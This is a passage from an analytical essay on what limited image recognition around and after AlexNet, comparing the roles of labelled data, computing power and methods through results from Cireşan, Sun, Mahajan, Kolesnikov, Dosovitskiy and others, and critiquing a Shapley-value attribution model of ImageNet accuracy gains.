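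A year later the group set records on a wider range of tasks by averaging several networks, and used no images beyond each task's own training set (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*).

| Task | Training images | Best earlier error | New error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 26,640 | 1.69% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 18.50% | 11.21% |
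| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 0.39% | 0.23% |
| Toys (NORB) | 291,600 | 5.00% | 2.70% |
| Handwritten Chinese characters | 938,679 | 10.01% | 6.5% |

The Chinese character dataset is the best example of a large labelled dataset that needed faster hardware. It had 3,755 categories and nearly as many training images as the ImageNet contest, though the images were much smaller, at 48 pixels on a side. With graphics processors, one pass through the training images took 3.4 hours, and training a network took a few days. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that training would have taken over a year without graphics processors.

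With NORB, a shortage of computing power may have looked like a shortage of data. The group wanted to match earlier results that used only a fifth of the available images. With that fifth, the new system had an error of 3.57%. With all the images and twice as many filters, the error fell to 2.70%, but the time per pass rose from under three minutes to 34 minutes.

These records show that deep networks could beat other methods without ImageNet, but not that they could have done so on ordinary photographs in many categories. Traffic signs follow standard designs, and the characters were centred on a plain background. CIFAR-10 is the closest to ImageNet, but it has 5,000 training images for each of its ten categories, about four times as many per category as the ImageNet contest. At 5,000 images per category, 1,000 categories would require 5 million labelled photographs.

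### A much larger computer with unlabelled images

If computing power had been the main shortage, a group with far more of it than the Toronto researchers should have done at least as well. For *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) ran 1,000 machines, with 16,000 processor cores in total, for three days. At 1 to 10 billion operations per core per second, that is 4 × 10¹⁸ to 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 10 to 90 times AlexNet's total. The true figure is probably near the low end, because some cores only read data or passed messages between machines.

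Their network had a billion parameters and learned from one frame each of 10 million YouTube videos, without labels. It learned by compressing each frame into a smaller set of numbers and reconstructing the frame from them. One of its units came to respond to faces. Used as a face detector, that unit was right 81.7% of the time on a test where always answering "no face" would score 64.8%. When the researchers removed the frames with faces from the training set, the score fell to 72.5%.

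For object recognition, they pre-trained the network on unlabelled images from both YouTube and ImageNet, then trained it on ImageNet's labelled images. They also trained the same network without the pre-training. The table compares these results with others on the collection of 10,184 categories. The estimate for AlexNet assumes 90 passes through about 4.5 million images, and the estimates for the two shallow systems cover only training their classifiers.

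| System | Estimated operations (units of 10¹⁶) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of visual words | 19 to 190 | 6.4% |
| Fisher vector, 2011 | 0.6 to 6 | 16.7% |
| Le and colleagues, labels only | not reported | 16.1% |
| Le and colleagues, with pre-training | 400 to 4,000 | 19.2% |
| AlexNet with an extra layer | about 170 | 32.6% |

Pre-training on unlabelled images raised accuracy by 3.1 points, and by 2.2 points on a larger version of ImageNet with 22,000 categories. Most of this computing power therefore went into a modest improvement. Without pre-training, the billion-parameter network did slightly worse than the Fisher vector. The accuracies are not all averaged in the same way, but this is unlikely to explain AlexNet's lead of more than 13 points over the pre-trained network.

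The difference in design probably explains much of that lead. AlexNet applies each filter at every position in the image, so what it learns from an ear in one corner helps it recognise ears anywhere. Le and colleagues gave every position its own filters, which made the network more flexible but left it with far more parameters to set from the same labels. Their result shows that a very large amount of computation could not make up for a less suitable method. They did not test a smaller computer or a convolutional design, so it can't show how much either change would have mattered.

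Le and colleagues suspected that slow training had held the field back. They argued that researchers usually shrank their datasets and networks to finish training in a practical time, and that the smaller scale kept the networks from learning complex features. This is plausible for ordinary research groups, but Google's cluster could already supply more operations than AlexNet used. By 2012 computing power was scarce in most laboratories, but not in all of them.

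### When computing power was the binding constraint

Computing power limited deep networks far more in 2002 than in 2012. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At that rate, in 2002, hardware of the same price would have needed between 18 months and 15 years to train AlexNet. That would have ruled out the experiment for almost everyone, even if ImageNet had existed.

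By 2007 the same calculation gives two to six months. That would still have been very slow for a design that depended on trial and error. Graphics processors had also only just become practical for such work. Programmers had to rewrite calculations as a series of drawing operations until that year, when NVIDIA released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards. Even so, a determined group with several machines might have managed it, whereas nobody had a million carefully labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. For this task, labels were probably the scarcer input from about 2007 until the contest released its training set in 2010.

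Between 2010 and 2012 the labels were available, but training a deep network on them required fast processors and software that could use those processors. Graphics cards were improving quickly. In their 2011 paper, Cireşan and colleagues found that moving to the next generation of card alone made their program two to three times faster. Computing power therefore held back deep networks for a short period after ImageNet appeared, though a university group could overcome this limit with two consumer graphics cards. Later methods reached AlexNet's accuracy with much less computation, so the limit was partly due to what researchers did not yet know.

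For Fisher vector systems, processor time was not the main constraint in any of these years. More memory or better compression had brought large gains by 2011, and after that the best documented improvement came from adding a layer. With AlexNet's two graphics cards, a Fisher vector group could have trained its classifiers faster in 2012, but by the Xerox group's measurements, ten times as much training would have closed less than a quarter of the 8.7-point gap.

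## What datasets of hundreds of millions of images added

In 2017 most researchers were still training their networks on the ImageNet contest's 1.2 million labelled photographs, although processors had become much faster and networks much larger since AlexNet. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues used 300 million images in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), but their network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 77.5% to 79.2%. Later groups gained several times as much from collections of this size, but they needed larger networks and longer training to do so.

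### 300 million images with labels from an algorithm

The photographs came from JFT-300M, a private Google collection that grew out of the data behind the company's image search. An algorithm chose the labels from the text of web pages, the links between pages and the behaviour of users. It started with more than a billion pairs of images and labels and kept the 375 million that looked most reliable, in 18,291 categories. About 20% of these labels are wrong, such as "tortoise" for some pictures of tortoiseshell glasses. The categories vary widely in size, with more than 2 million images of flowers and 131 of train conductors.

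Sun and colleagues trained a 101-layer residual network on 50 graphics processors for two months, which allowed only four passes through the images. They then fine-tuned it for several tasks and compared it with a network of the same design pre-trained on the ImageNet contest's images. The COCO and PASCAL detection scores are both mean average precision, but COCO's version is stricter about the position of the boxes. The segmentation score measures how well the predicted outlines of objects overlap with the true ones.

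| Task | ImageNet only | JFT-300M only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification, top-1 | 77.5% | not reported | 79.2% |
| COCO detection | 34.3% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| PASCAL detection | 76.3% | 81.4% | 81.3% |
| PASCAL segmentation | 73.6% | 75.3% | 76.5% |

As the dataset grew from 1.28 million to 300 million images, top-1 error on ImageNet fell from 22.5% to 20.8%. The dataset had doubled almost eight times, so accuracy rose by about 0.2 points per doubling. Below 1.2 million images, the version of AlexNet that used 128-pixel photographs had gained about 5 points per doubling. If the power law from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* had continued to hold, the error would have fallen to about 4%.

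The power law describes what happens when researchers add more images of the same kind, with equally good labels. JFT-300M has different photographs and worse labels, so its results were likely to fall somewhat short of the power law's prediction. It also contains near-copies of 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, which could have inflated the result, but accuracy hardly changed when Sun and colleagues removed those 5,536 images from the test.

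On these figures, a deep network of fixed size levels off as data grows, although people often say that only shallow systems do. Its score on PASCAL detection rose by about 0.6 points per doubling of the data, while the long Fisher vector encoding had gained 1.2 points per doubling on PASCAL classification with Flickr images. The tasks differ, and the Fisher vector's gain came at a much smaller scale, so this doesn't show that Fisher vectors make better use of data. It does show that depth alone did not make AlexNet's successors improve rapidly.

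### How much of the curve was computation

Sun and colleagues also pre-trained the network on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Its detection and segmentation scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tripling of the images raised the scores by a similar amount. They did not plot this relationship for ImageNet classification.

The curve mixes the effects of data and computation, because every network made four passes through its own subset, and larger subsets therefore meant more training. Going from 30 million to 300 million images raised the COCO score from 31.9% to 36.8%, or about 1.5 points per doubling. In a separate measurement that used all 300 million images throughout, going from 1.3 to 4 passes raised the score from 35.0% to 36.8%, or about 1.1 points per doubling of computation. That second figure may be too high, because the scores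 for shorter training came from snapshots taken partway through a longer run. Even so, much of the apparent benefit of more images may have come from more training.

The same experiments show the value of ImageNet's careful checking. On this COCO test, a network pre-trained on ImageNet for 150 passes scored 34.5%, more than one pre-trained on 30 million JFT images. The two runs took roughly similar amounts of computation, though the ImageNet run was somewhat longer. ImageNet's hand-checked images were therefore a slightly better starting point for a detector than about 25 times as many images labelled by an algorithm. The number of categories mattered little. When Sun and colleagues used 30 million JFT images from ImageNet's categories alone, the score was 31.2%, compared with 31.9% for all 18,291 categories.

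### The plateau with Flickr captions

Two years earlier, Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues had found in *Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data* (2015) that adding images eventually stopped helping. They trained networks on about 99 million Flickr photographs to predict which words appeared in each photograph's title, caption and hashtags. Nobody had checked these words, and many captions don't describe the picture. AlexNet got much better at predicting the words as the dataset grew beyond a million images, but its performance levelled off after about 50 million.

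The researchers measured what the networks had learned by keeping each one fixed and training a linear classifier on its output. The table includes GoogLeNet, a deeper but narrower network that came after AlexNet.

| Test | AlexNet, ImageNet labels | AlexNet, Flickr words | GoogLeNet, ImageNet labels | GoogLeNet, Flickr words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL objects | 59.8% | 62.4% | 77.1% | 73.2% |
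| SUN scenes | 41.4% | 42.7% | 48.8% | 44.4% |
| Flowers | 80.3% | 69.7% | 79.1% | 65.8% |
| ImageNet categories | 53.6% | 34.9% | 69.9% | 33.6% |

Training AlexNet on Flickr's words worked as well as training it on ImageNet's labels for PASCAL and SUN, but much less well for telling similar flowers apart. GoogLeNet did better on every test when trained on ImageNet's labels. Joulin and colleagues suspected that the networks, particularly GoogLeNet, had too little capacity for data as varied as Flickr's. GoogLeNet's design may also have suited ImageNet, the dataset researchers usually used to compare designs.

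Sun and colleagues suggest that the plateau arose partly because Flickr's photographs are less varied than those of the whole web and its labels are noisier, but they consider the small size of the networks more important. Their results give some support to this. Pre-training on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet raised the COCO score of a 50-layer network by about 1.9 points and that of a 152-layer network by about 3. However, they did not train AlexNet on JFT-300M, so they could not separate the effect of the network from that of Flickr's labels.

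The AlexNet results also suggest what a group without ImageNet could have done in 2012. Flickr already had millions of photographs with words attached, and AlexNet could learn good general features from them without paid labelling. But this took tens of millions of photographs and up to two weeks of training on four graphics processors. The group could have made up for the missing labels only by using far more computing power, and it would still have done badly on ImageNet's own categories.

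### Larger networks gained more from the same images

Facebook's researchers used a still larger source of free labels, Instagram hashtags. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues trained networks to predict the hashtags of up to 3.5 billion public photographs. They used WordNet to merge hashtags with the same meaning, such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos, and did little other cleaning. One network took about 22 days to train on 336 graphics processors.

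A network with 193 million parameters reached 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet after training on 940 million Instagram images, with hashtags chosen to match ImageNet's categories, and then fine-tuning on ImageNet. Without the Instagram images, it reached 79.6%. A network with 829 million parameters reached 85.4% with the Instagram images, but without them it hardly did better than the smaller network. The extra capacity was therefore useful only with the larger dataset.

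Mahajan and colleagues then varied the number of images from 3.5 million to 3.5 billion. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the dataset grew by the same factor, and larger networks gained more. The gains shrank between 1 billion and 3.5 billion images. In object detection, their smallest network gained little or nothing from the larger datasets, and sometimes did worse.

Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, showed that a network could learn much more from the same images Sun and colleagues used. They trained their largest residual network, with 928 million parameters, on JFT-300M for 40 passes instead of four. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, it reached 87.5% accuracy. The same network reached 81.3% with only the contest's images and 85.4% with the full ImageNet collection of 14 million. JFT-300M added 6.2 points over the contest's images alone,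 compared with 1.7 points in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

Kolesnikov and colleagues found that a 50-layer network could do worse after training on JFT-300M's 300 million images than on ImageNet's 14 million. A researcher who tested only a small network would have concluded that more images did not help. Results with the short Fisher vector had been misleading in the same way.

More images could also make results worse if the amount of computation stayed the same. The usual training schedule for the ImageNet contest processes about 100 million images, counting repeats. When the researchers used this schedule for the full collection of 14 million, the network did worse on the contest's test than one trained on the contest's images alone. With three or ten times as much training, the larger collection gave clearly better results. On JFT-300M, a network seemed to have stopped improving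 after eight weeks of processor time, but it had clearly improved after eight months. The Toronto group had faced the same shortage of computation with the full ImageNet collection in 2012.

### A design that depends more on data

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, which builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. The Vision Transformer relies on fewer such assumptions. It cuts the image into square patches, usually 16 pixels on a side, and turns each into a list of numbers. Each layer updates every patch's numbers with information from all the other patches, weighted according to what the patches contain. The network must learn from examples which patches are neighbours and how position matters.

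In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) pre-trained Vision Transformers of several sizes on three datasets, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The table shows the top-1 accuracy of two of the models.

| Pre-training images | 86 million parameters | 307 million parameters | Lead of the larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet contest) | 77.9% | 76.5% | −1.4 points |
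| 14 million (full ImageNet) | 84.0% | 85.2% | 1.2 points |
| 303 million (JFT-300M) | 84.2% | 87.1% | 3.0 points |

The larger network did worse than the smaller one on the smallest dataset and better on the other two. The smaller network gained almost nothing from the last twentyfold increase in images. On JFT-300M the larger network made twice as many passes over the data, which added 0.8 points to its lead, but it would have been ahead without the extra passes.

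Dosovitskiy and colleagues also compared Vision Transformers with convolutional networks on subsets of JFT-300M. A small Vision Transformer did much worse than a 50-layer residual network of about the same speed when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million or more. Like Fisher vectors in 2012, convolutional networks were now the method that had more built-in assumptions and did better on smaller datasets. The crossover came at a much larger dataset size than AlexNet's, somewhere between 9 million and 90 million images.

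Better training methods later changed that comparison. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had deliberately used the same settings for every subset, without extra protection against overfitting on the small ones. According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a method called DeiT challenged the claim that Vision Transformers need huge datasets, and residual networks reached similar accuracy with modern training. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues note in *DINOv3* (2025) that matching the original Vision Transformer's results without JFT takes substantial effort. The amount of data a method needs therefore depends on how well researchers can train it, as it did for convolutional networks on small collections.

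With these results, it is possible to compare the value of extra images across networks. If A₁ is the accuracy after pre-training on D₁ images and A₂ the accuracy after D₂, then

gain per doubling = (A₂ − A₁) / log₂(D₂/D₁).

In every row of the table, D₁ is the contest's training set.

| Source | Network | Larger dataset | Total gain on ImageNet | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 101-layer residual network | 300 million | 1.7 points | 0.2 |
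| Mahajan and colleagues | 193 million parameters | 940 million | 4.6 points | 0.5 |
| Mahajan and colleagues | 829 million parameters | 940 million | 5.6 points | 0.6 |
| Kolesnikov and colleagues | 928 million parameters | 300 million | 6.2 points | 0.8 |
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | Vision Transformer, 86 million parameters | 303 million | 6.2 points | 0.8 |
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | Vision Transformer, 307 million parameters | 303 million | 10.6 points | 1.3 |

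The gain from JFT-300M was six times as large in the last row as in the first. The last gain is so large partly because the large Vision Transformer did badly when trained only on the contest's images. Training length also differed among the studies. But the comparison supports a more careful version of the belief about deep networks and data, namely that these networks could keep using more data because researchers could keep making them larger and training them for longer. Fisher vectors also gained more from data when they were longer, but nobody found an equally simple way to keep extending them.

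### When model size, data or computation is the limit

In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues varied network size, dataset size and computing power. Their networks had between 5 million and 2 billion parameters, and their datasets had between 1 million and 3 billion images. Most of the images came from JFT-3B, a larger version of JFT-300M with partly automated labelling. They usually tested a network by training a linear classifier on its output, using only ten labelled images from each ImageNet category.

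Either data or computing power could limit accuracy. The smallest network was as accurate with 30 million training images as with 3 billion, because it was too small to benefit from more. The error rate of a network with about 300 million parameters stayed at 27% on 30 million images, however long it trained, but fell to 19% on the larger datasets. The largest networks were still improving when the dataset grew from 1 billion to 3 billion images.

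For the best combination of size and training at each level of computation, the error followed

E = a(C + d)⁻ᵇ + c,

where C is training compute and a, b, c and d are constants. As C grows, the error approaches c instead of zero, so some error would remain even with unlimited computation. The constant d keeps the error finite when there is almost no computation, which the simpler sum of a compute term and a label term fails to do.

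Larger networks also learned more from each image. The smallest network had to process almost 100 times as many images as the one with 300 million parameters to reach the same accuracy with ten labels per category. When the researchers fine-tuned both networks on all of ImageNet, the factor was about 20. A group with a powerful computer but limited data can therefore partly make up for the shortage by training a larger network, as long as there is enough data to prevent overfitting.

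Replacing JFT-300M with JFT-3B improved accuracy by about one point at the same network size and training length. The gain appeared before the networks had completed one pass through JFT-300M, so repeated images can't have caused it. JFT-3B must have been better in some other way, perhaps in its labels or its choice of images. The number of images therefore doesn't fully measure how much data a network has.

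### How exact the labels had to be

Hashtags are a poor substitute for ImageNet's labels in several ways. People use them to make photographs easy to find, and *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) points out that a tag such as #repost is unrelated to what the picture shows. Hashtags also omit most of what is in a photograph, and all but a few extremely common ones are rare.

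Mahajan and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly replacing some hashtags with others. With a billion images, replacing 10% lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. The 128-pixel version of AlexNet had lost 7 points when 32% of ImageNet's labels were wrong. Accurate labels evidently mattered much less for networks trained on a billion images, though the Instagram labels were already noisy before the researchers added errors.

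Choosing suitable labels still improved accuracy. On the contest's 1,000 categories, networks trained with 1,500 matching hashtags did better than those trained on twice as many images with 17,000 general ones. On a version of ImageNet with 9,000 categories, however, accuracy was about 7 points higher with the 17,000 hashtags than with the 1,500. Using the rarer hashtags more often in training also added 5 to 6 points, without extra images or human checking.

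### Captions and images without labels

CLIP and ALIGN, two systems from 2021, learned from ordinary captions instead of a fixed list of categories. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and text belong together and dissimilar when they don't. To classify a new photograph, the system compares it with the names of the possible categories and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of those categories. After further training on ImageNet's labels, CLIP reached 85.4% accuracy and ALIGN 88.6%, according to Zhai and colleagues, whose own largest network reached 90.45%.

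People still write the captions, but they do so for other purposes, and researchers can collect them at almost no cost per image. Collections of captioned images soon reached the billions. Siméoni and colleagues report that SigLIP 2, a 2025 system, was trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs, and that the largest version of another system, Perception Encoder, was trained on 86 billion.

Self-supervised methods need no text. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer to predict the average colour of missing patches. After fine-tuning on ImageNet it reached 79.9% accuracy, about 2 points better than training from scratch and 4 points worse than pre-training with labels. Meta's DINOv3, released in 2025, trains one network to imitate the output of another, whose parameters are a running average of the first network's. Its largest version has 6.7 billion parameters.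 When Siméoni and colleagues kept it fixed and trained only a linear classifier on ImageNet's labels, it was about as accurate as the best networks trained with labels or captions, and it did considerably better than them on tasks that require detail about each part of an image.

Training without labels still required choosing images. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) reports that the DINOv3 training set came from about 17 billion public Instagram images, of which an automatic process selected 1.7 billion. Siméoni and colleagues, who trained DINOv3, also mixed in a small share of the ImageNet contest's photographs. They write that it is generally unclear how to collect useful images from unlabelled collections. So the people who chose and checked ImageNet's photographs contributed to DINOv3, even though the network trained without their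 labels.

### From 1 billion to 100 billion captioned images

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the largest published test of extra data. The researchers collected 100 billion pairs of images and text from the web and trained the same networks separately on the full set, a random tenth and a random hundredth. Every network processed 100 billion examples, so those trained on 1 billion pairs processed each pair 100 times. Computation was therefore equal, and any difference in accuracy came from the data.

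These are the error rates of their largest network. In the geographical tests, the network had to identify where a photograph came from, given ten labelled examples per place.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-100, zero-shot | 23.5% | 19.8% | 21.4% |
| Landmarks, zero-shot | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
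| Origin of photographs of homes (Dollar Street) | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Region of origin of objects (GeoDE) | 54.6% | 47.6% | 44.7% |

The first tenfold increase, from 1 billion to 10 billion pairs, improved ImageNet accuracy by 4 points, or 1.2 per doubling. The second, to 100 billion, improved it by 0.7 points, or 0.2 per doubling. Across the established benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between 10 billion and 100 billion pairs. They also estimated that with unlimited computation, ImageNet error would fall to 26.7%, 24.5% and 23.3% for the three datasets. If those extrapolations are right, a hundredfold increase in data would eventually lower the error by only about 3 points.

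The last tenfold increase, to 100 billion pairs, still helped a great deal on the geographical tests. The web contains fewer pictures from some parts of the world, so a collection may have to be very large to include enough of them. The increase also helped with rare languages. Telugu, for example, accounts for less than 0.04% of the collection, and the network became noticeably better at matching Telugu captions to images.

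Careful selection was an alternative to size for the familiar tests. Wang and colleagues used CLIP to pick 5 billion English pairs whose text matched the image. Models trained on these pairs were more accurate on Western benchmarks than models trained on an unfiltered English set of the same size. They did worse on cultural diversity, so the filter had probably removed many of the unusual images that the larger collection was meant to provide.

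### What people still have to label

Human labelling no longer limits the recognition of common objects in ordinary photographs. The network that Wang and colleagues trained on 100 billion image-text pairs got 75% of ImageNet's images right on its first guess without training on ImageNet's labels. Zeiler and Fergus's variant of AlexNet, trained on all 1.2 million labels, scored over 13 points lower. Zhai and colleagues' largest network reached 84.9% with ten labelled images per category, or 10,000 in total. Such a network has already learned to distinguish most objects, so the few labels serve mainly to define the categories.

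Labels remain more important when the task requires information that web text rarely contains. Captions and hashtags name things but seldom give their exact position. Mahajan and colleagues found that pre-training on hashtags improved object detection mainly by improving the choice of category. On a task of locating points on the human body, it lowered the score from 67.0% to 65.3%. DINOv3 has made the features for such tasks much better, but people still have to draw the boxes or outlines used to train and test the final system. For COCO, that work took more than 20,000 hours, according to Joulin and colleagues.

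*UltraBench 2* (2026) uses DINOv3, which was trained on general photographs, as a strong starting point for analysing medical ultrasound, then trains it further for each task. General photographs can thus reduce the number of expert labels a hospital needs, but they don't contain the expert's diagnosis. For self-driving cars, rare events matter most. Emam and colleagues reported in 2021 that Tesla's cars used an algorithm to choose the most informative scenes, which people then labelled. Images were plentiful, but people's time to label them was scarce.

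Even for ordinary photographs, people still have to decide which answers are correct. When Kolesnikov and colleagues showed human raters the mistakes of their best network on ImageNet, the raters clearly preferred the official label to the network's answer in only 19% of cases. Mahajan and colleagues had people review their networks' wrong answers and counted an answer as right if at least four out of five reviewers accepted it. This raised the accuracy of the network trained on 3.5 billion images to 90.4%, and of the network trained only on the contest's images to 87.5%. Much of the remaining error on ImageNet therefore comes from its labels, and more training data or computation cannot remove it.

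## Dividing the gain among data, compute and methods

Between 2012 and 2022, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from about 63% to over 90%, while datasets, computing budgets and methods all improved together. In the best-known division of that gain, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute only about a tenth of it to data. That share is weak evidence of how much AlexNet depended on ImageNet, because it mostly reflects what datasets larger than ImageNet added. It also depends on the convention used to divide the gain, since there is no unique way to divide a gain among causes that work together.

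### Why the shares depend on the order

In the following invented example, researchers test a shallow and a deep system on a small and a large dataset.

| Accuracy | Small dataset | Large dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow system | 60% | 70% |
| Deep system | 55% | 80% |

Replacing the shallow system and small dataset with the deep system and large dataset raises accuracy by 20 points. If the researchers enlarge the dataset first, accuracy rises by 10 points, and the deep system then adds another 10, so data gets 50% of the credit. If they switch to the deep system first, accuracy falls by 5 points, and the larger dataset then adds 25, so data gets 125% of the credit and the method gets −25%.

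Both calculations use the same four numbers correctly. Their results differ because the large dataset improves the deep system by 15 points more than the shallow one, and those 15 points count toward whichever change comes second in the calculation.

The usual solution is the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, which averages over all the possible orders. In the example, data gets (10 + 25)/2 = 17.5 points and the method gets (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5, or 87.5% and 12.5% of the gain. With n causes there are n! orders, and the credit for cause i is

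(1/n!) Σ (accuracy just after cause i changes − accuracy just before),

where the sum runs over all the orders. The credits always add up to the total gain, and two causes with identical effects get equal credit.

Averaging gives a single answer by splitting the 15 points equally, but the four accuracies don't require an equal split. A historian might prefer the first order, because ImageNet appeared before AlexNet, and credit data with 10 points. An engineer who wanted to know how much accuracy the deep system would lose without the large dataset would credit data with 25 points.

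The deep system leads by 10 points on the large dataset but trails by 5 on the small one. Its lead is therefore entirely a data effect, although the Shapley value assigns part of the 20-point gain, a separate quantity, to the method.

### Accuracy as the product of two limits

Erdil and Besiroglu applied this averaging to a statistical model of more than 100 published image classifiers. The model predicts top-1 accuracy on ImageNet as

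accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. One factor represents the limit that compute places on accuracy, and the other represents the limit from data. If either factor is small, improving the other does little good. The fitted values of C and D are

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute / AlexNet's compute)

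D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images / 1.28 million).

The year terms represent improvements in methods. Erdil and Besiroglu could not measure a method's quality directly, so they assumed that methods improved at a constant rate and estimated from the fit how much this helped with each limit. They took at most three models from each paper and excluded networks designed by computer search and later re-implementations of old models.

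On the compute side, the year coefficient is about as large as the coefficient for compute, so a year of better methods helped about as much as multiplying compute by e, or about 2.7. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better methods had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. On the data side, the year coefficient is so small that it could be zero.

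They then calculated Shapley shares for pairs of well-known networks, averaging over the six orders in which methods, compute and data can change. BiT-L is Kolesnikov and colleagues' largest network, the two ViT models are Vision Transformers, and ResNeXt-101 is a type of residual network.

| From | To | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
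| AlexNet | BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

Epoch AI summarises the results as roughly 45% of the gain from compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from data, and adds that more than three-quarters of the algorithmic share came from using compute more effectively. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, for example, methods that saved compute account for 36.0% of the gain and methods that made better use of data for 5.6%. The shares hardly change when Erdil and Besiroglu measure accuracy in log-odds instead of percentage points.

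Data gets no credit in the first row because AlexNet and ResNet-50 trained on the same 1.28 million photographs. A Shapley value divides a change among the inputs that changed, so an input that stayed the same gets nothing, even if both networks needed it. In the last row, which starts from a later network, data's share is over a quarter.

### Testing the model at AlexNet's inputs

For AlexNet's year, compute and number of images, the logarithms and the year terms are all zero, so the two factors are 0.709 and 0.856. Their product, 60.7%, is close to AlexNet's actual accuracy of about 63%. Changing one input at a time gives these predictions.

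| Change | Effect on predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ten times more compute | +5.8 points |
| Ten times more images | +1.2 points |
| Methods of 2017 | +12.5 points |
| Ten times less compute | −6.7 points |
| Ten times fewer images | −1.3 points |

The last prediction is far too small. *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* reports that a similar network lost 16.6 points when the number of images was cut only sixfold. The model predicts a loss of 1.0 point for that cut.

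The prediction gets stranger with still fewer images. With AlexNet's compute and 1,280 images, little more than one per category, the model predicts an accuracy of 56%. With a single image, it predicts 50%. In the model, matching the benefit of ten times more compute would take over two million times more images. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the model may fail far outside the range of its data, so it could still describe the networks they studied, but it can't be used to estimate what AlexNet would have done without ImageNet.

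Cutting the number of images sixfold lowers the model's prediction by 6.1 points, much less than the measured loss, even if compute falls along with the number of images.

### Why the estimated effect of data is so small

Almost every network in the sample had at least 1.28 million training images, because the researchers who built them could all download ImageNet. If no network in the sample had as few as 100,000 images, a statistical fit can only estimate how much worse one would perform with that few by extrapolating from the pattern above 1.28 million.

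Above that size, the model is reasonably accurate. For a 2019 network with unlimited compute, it predicts that 300 million images would add 3.4 points over the contest's images alone. Sun and colleagues measured a gain of 1.7 points, and Kolesnikov and colleagues measured 6.2, though with longer training.

The model also gives an image from JFT-300M the same weight as a carefully checked one from ImageNet, so the fit probably understates the value of adding more images of equal quality. The effect was much stronger in experiments that added similar images. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* reports an exponent of 0.309 for top-1 error, about five times the fitted 0.063. With the fitted exponent, doubling the dataset removes only about 4% of the data term.

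Even within their sample, Erdil and Besiroglu had too little variation to estimate the data coefficients precisely. They describe these as poorly identified without priors, which are assumptions about plausible values built into the fit. They used priors centred on zero. Without them, about 5% of the fits to resampled data gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. The narrow interval around 0.063 (0.038 to 0.089) therefore depends partly on the priors. It also rests on the assumption that one coefficient applies at every dataset size.

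The most important limitation for the 2012 question is that the series begins with AlexNet. It contains no Fisher vector systems, so the year terms describe improvements to deep networks, not the change from shallow to deep. ImageNet had also already appeared, so the 10% share measures how much bigger datasets helped after 2012 and does not depend on how many labels AlexNet needed.

### The compute needed to match AlexNet

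A more direct way to measure improvements in methods is to fix the accuracy and track how much computation is needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained a series of published networks on ImageNet and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. (This is the accuracy of a single network, without the averaging that contest entrants used.) By 2019 the number had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. They estimate that Moore's law made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same period.

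| Network | Reduction in passes over the data | Reduction in operations per pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Hernandez and Brown call the reduction in passes "data efficiency". The term is misleading in a debate about labels, because every network still trained on the full set of labelled photographs. EfficientNet-B0 went through them about four times instead of 90, which saved computation but no labelling work. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether later networks needed fewer labels.

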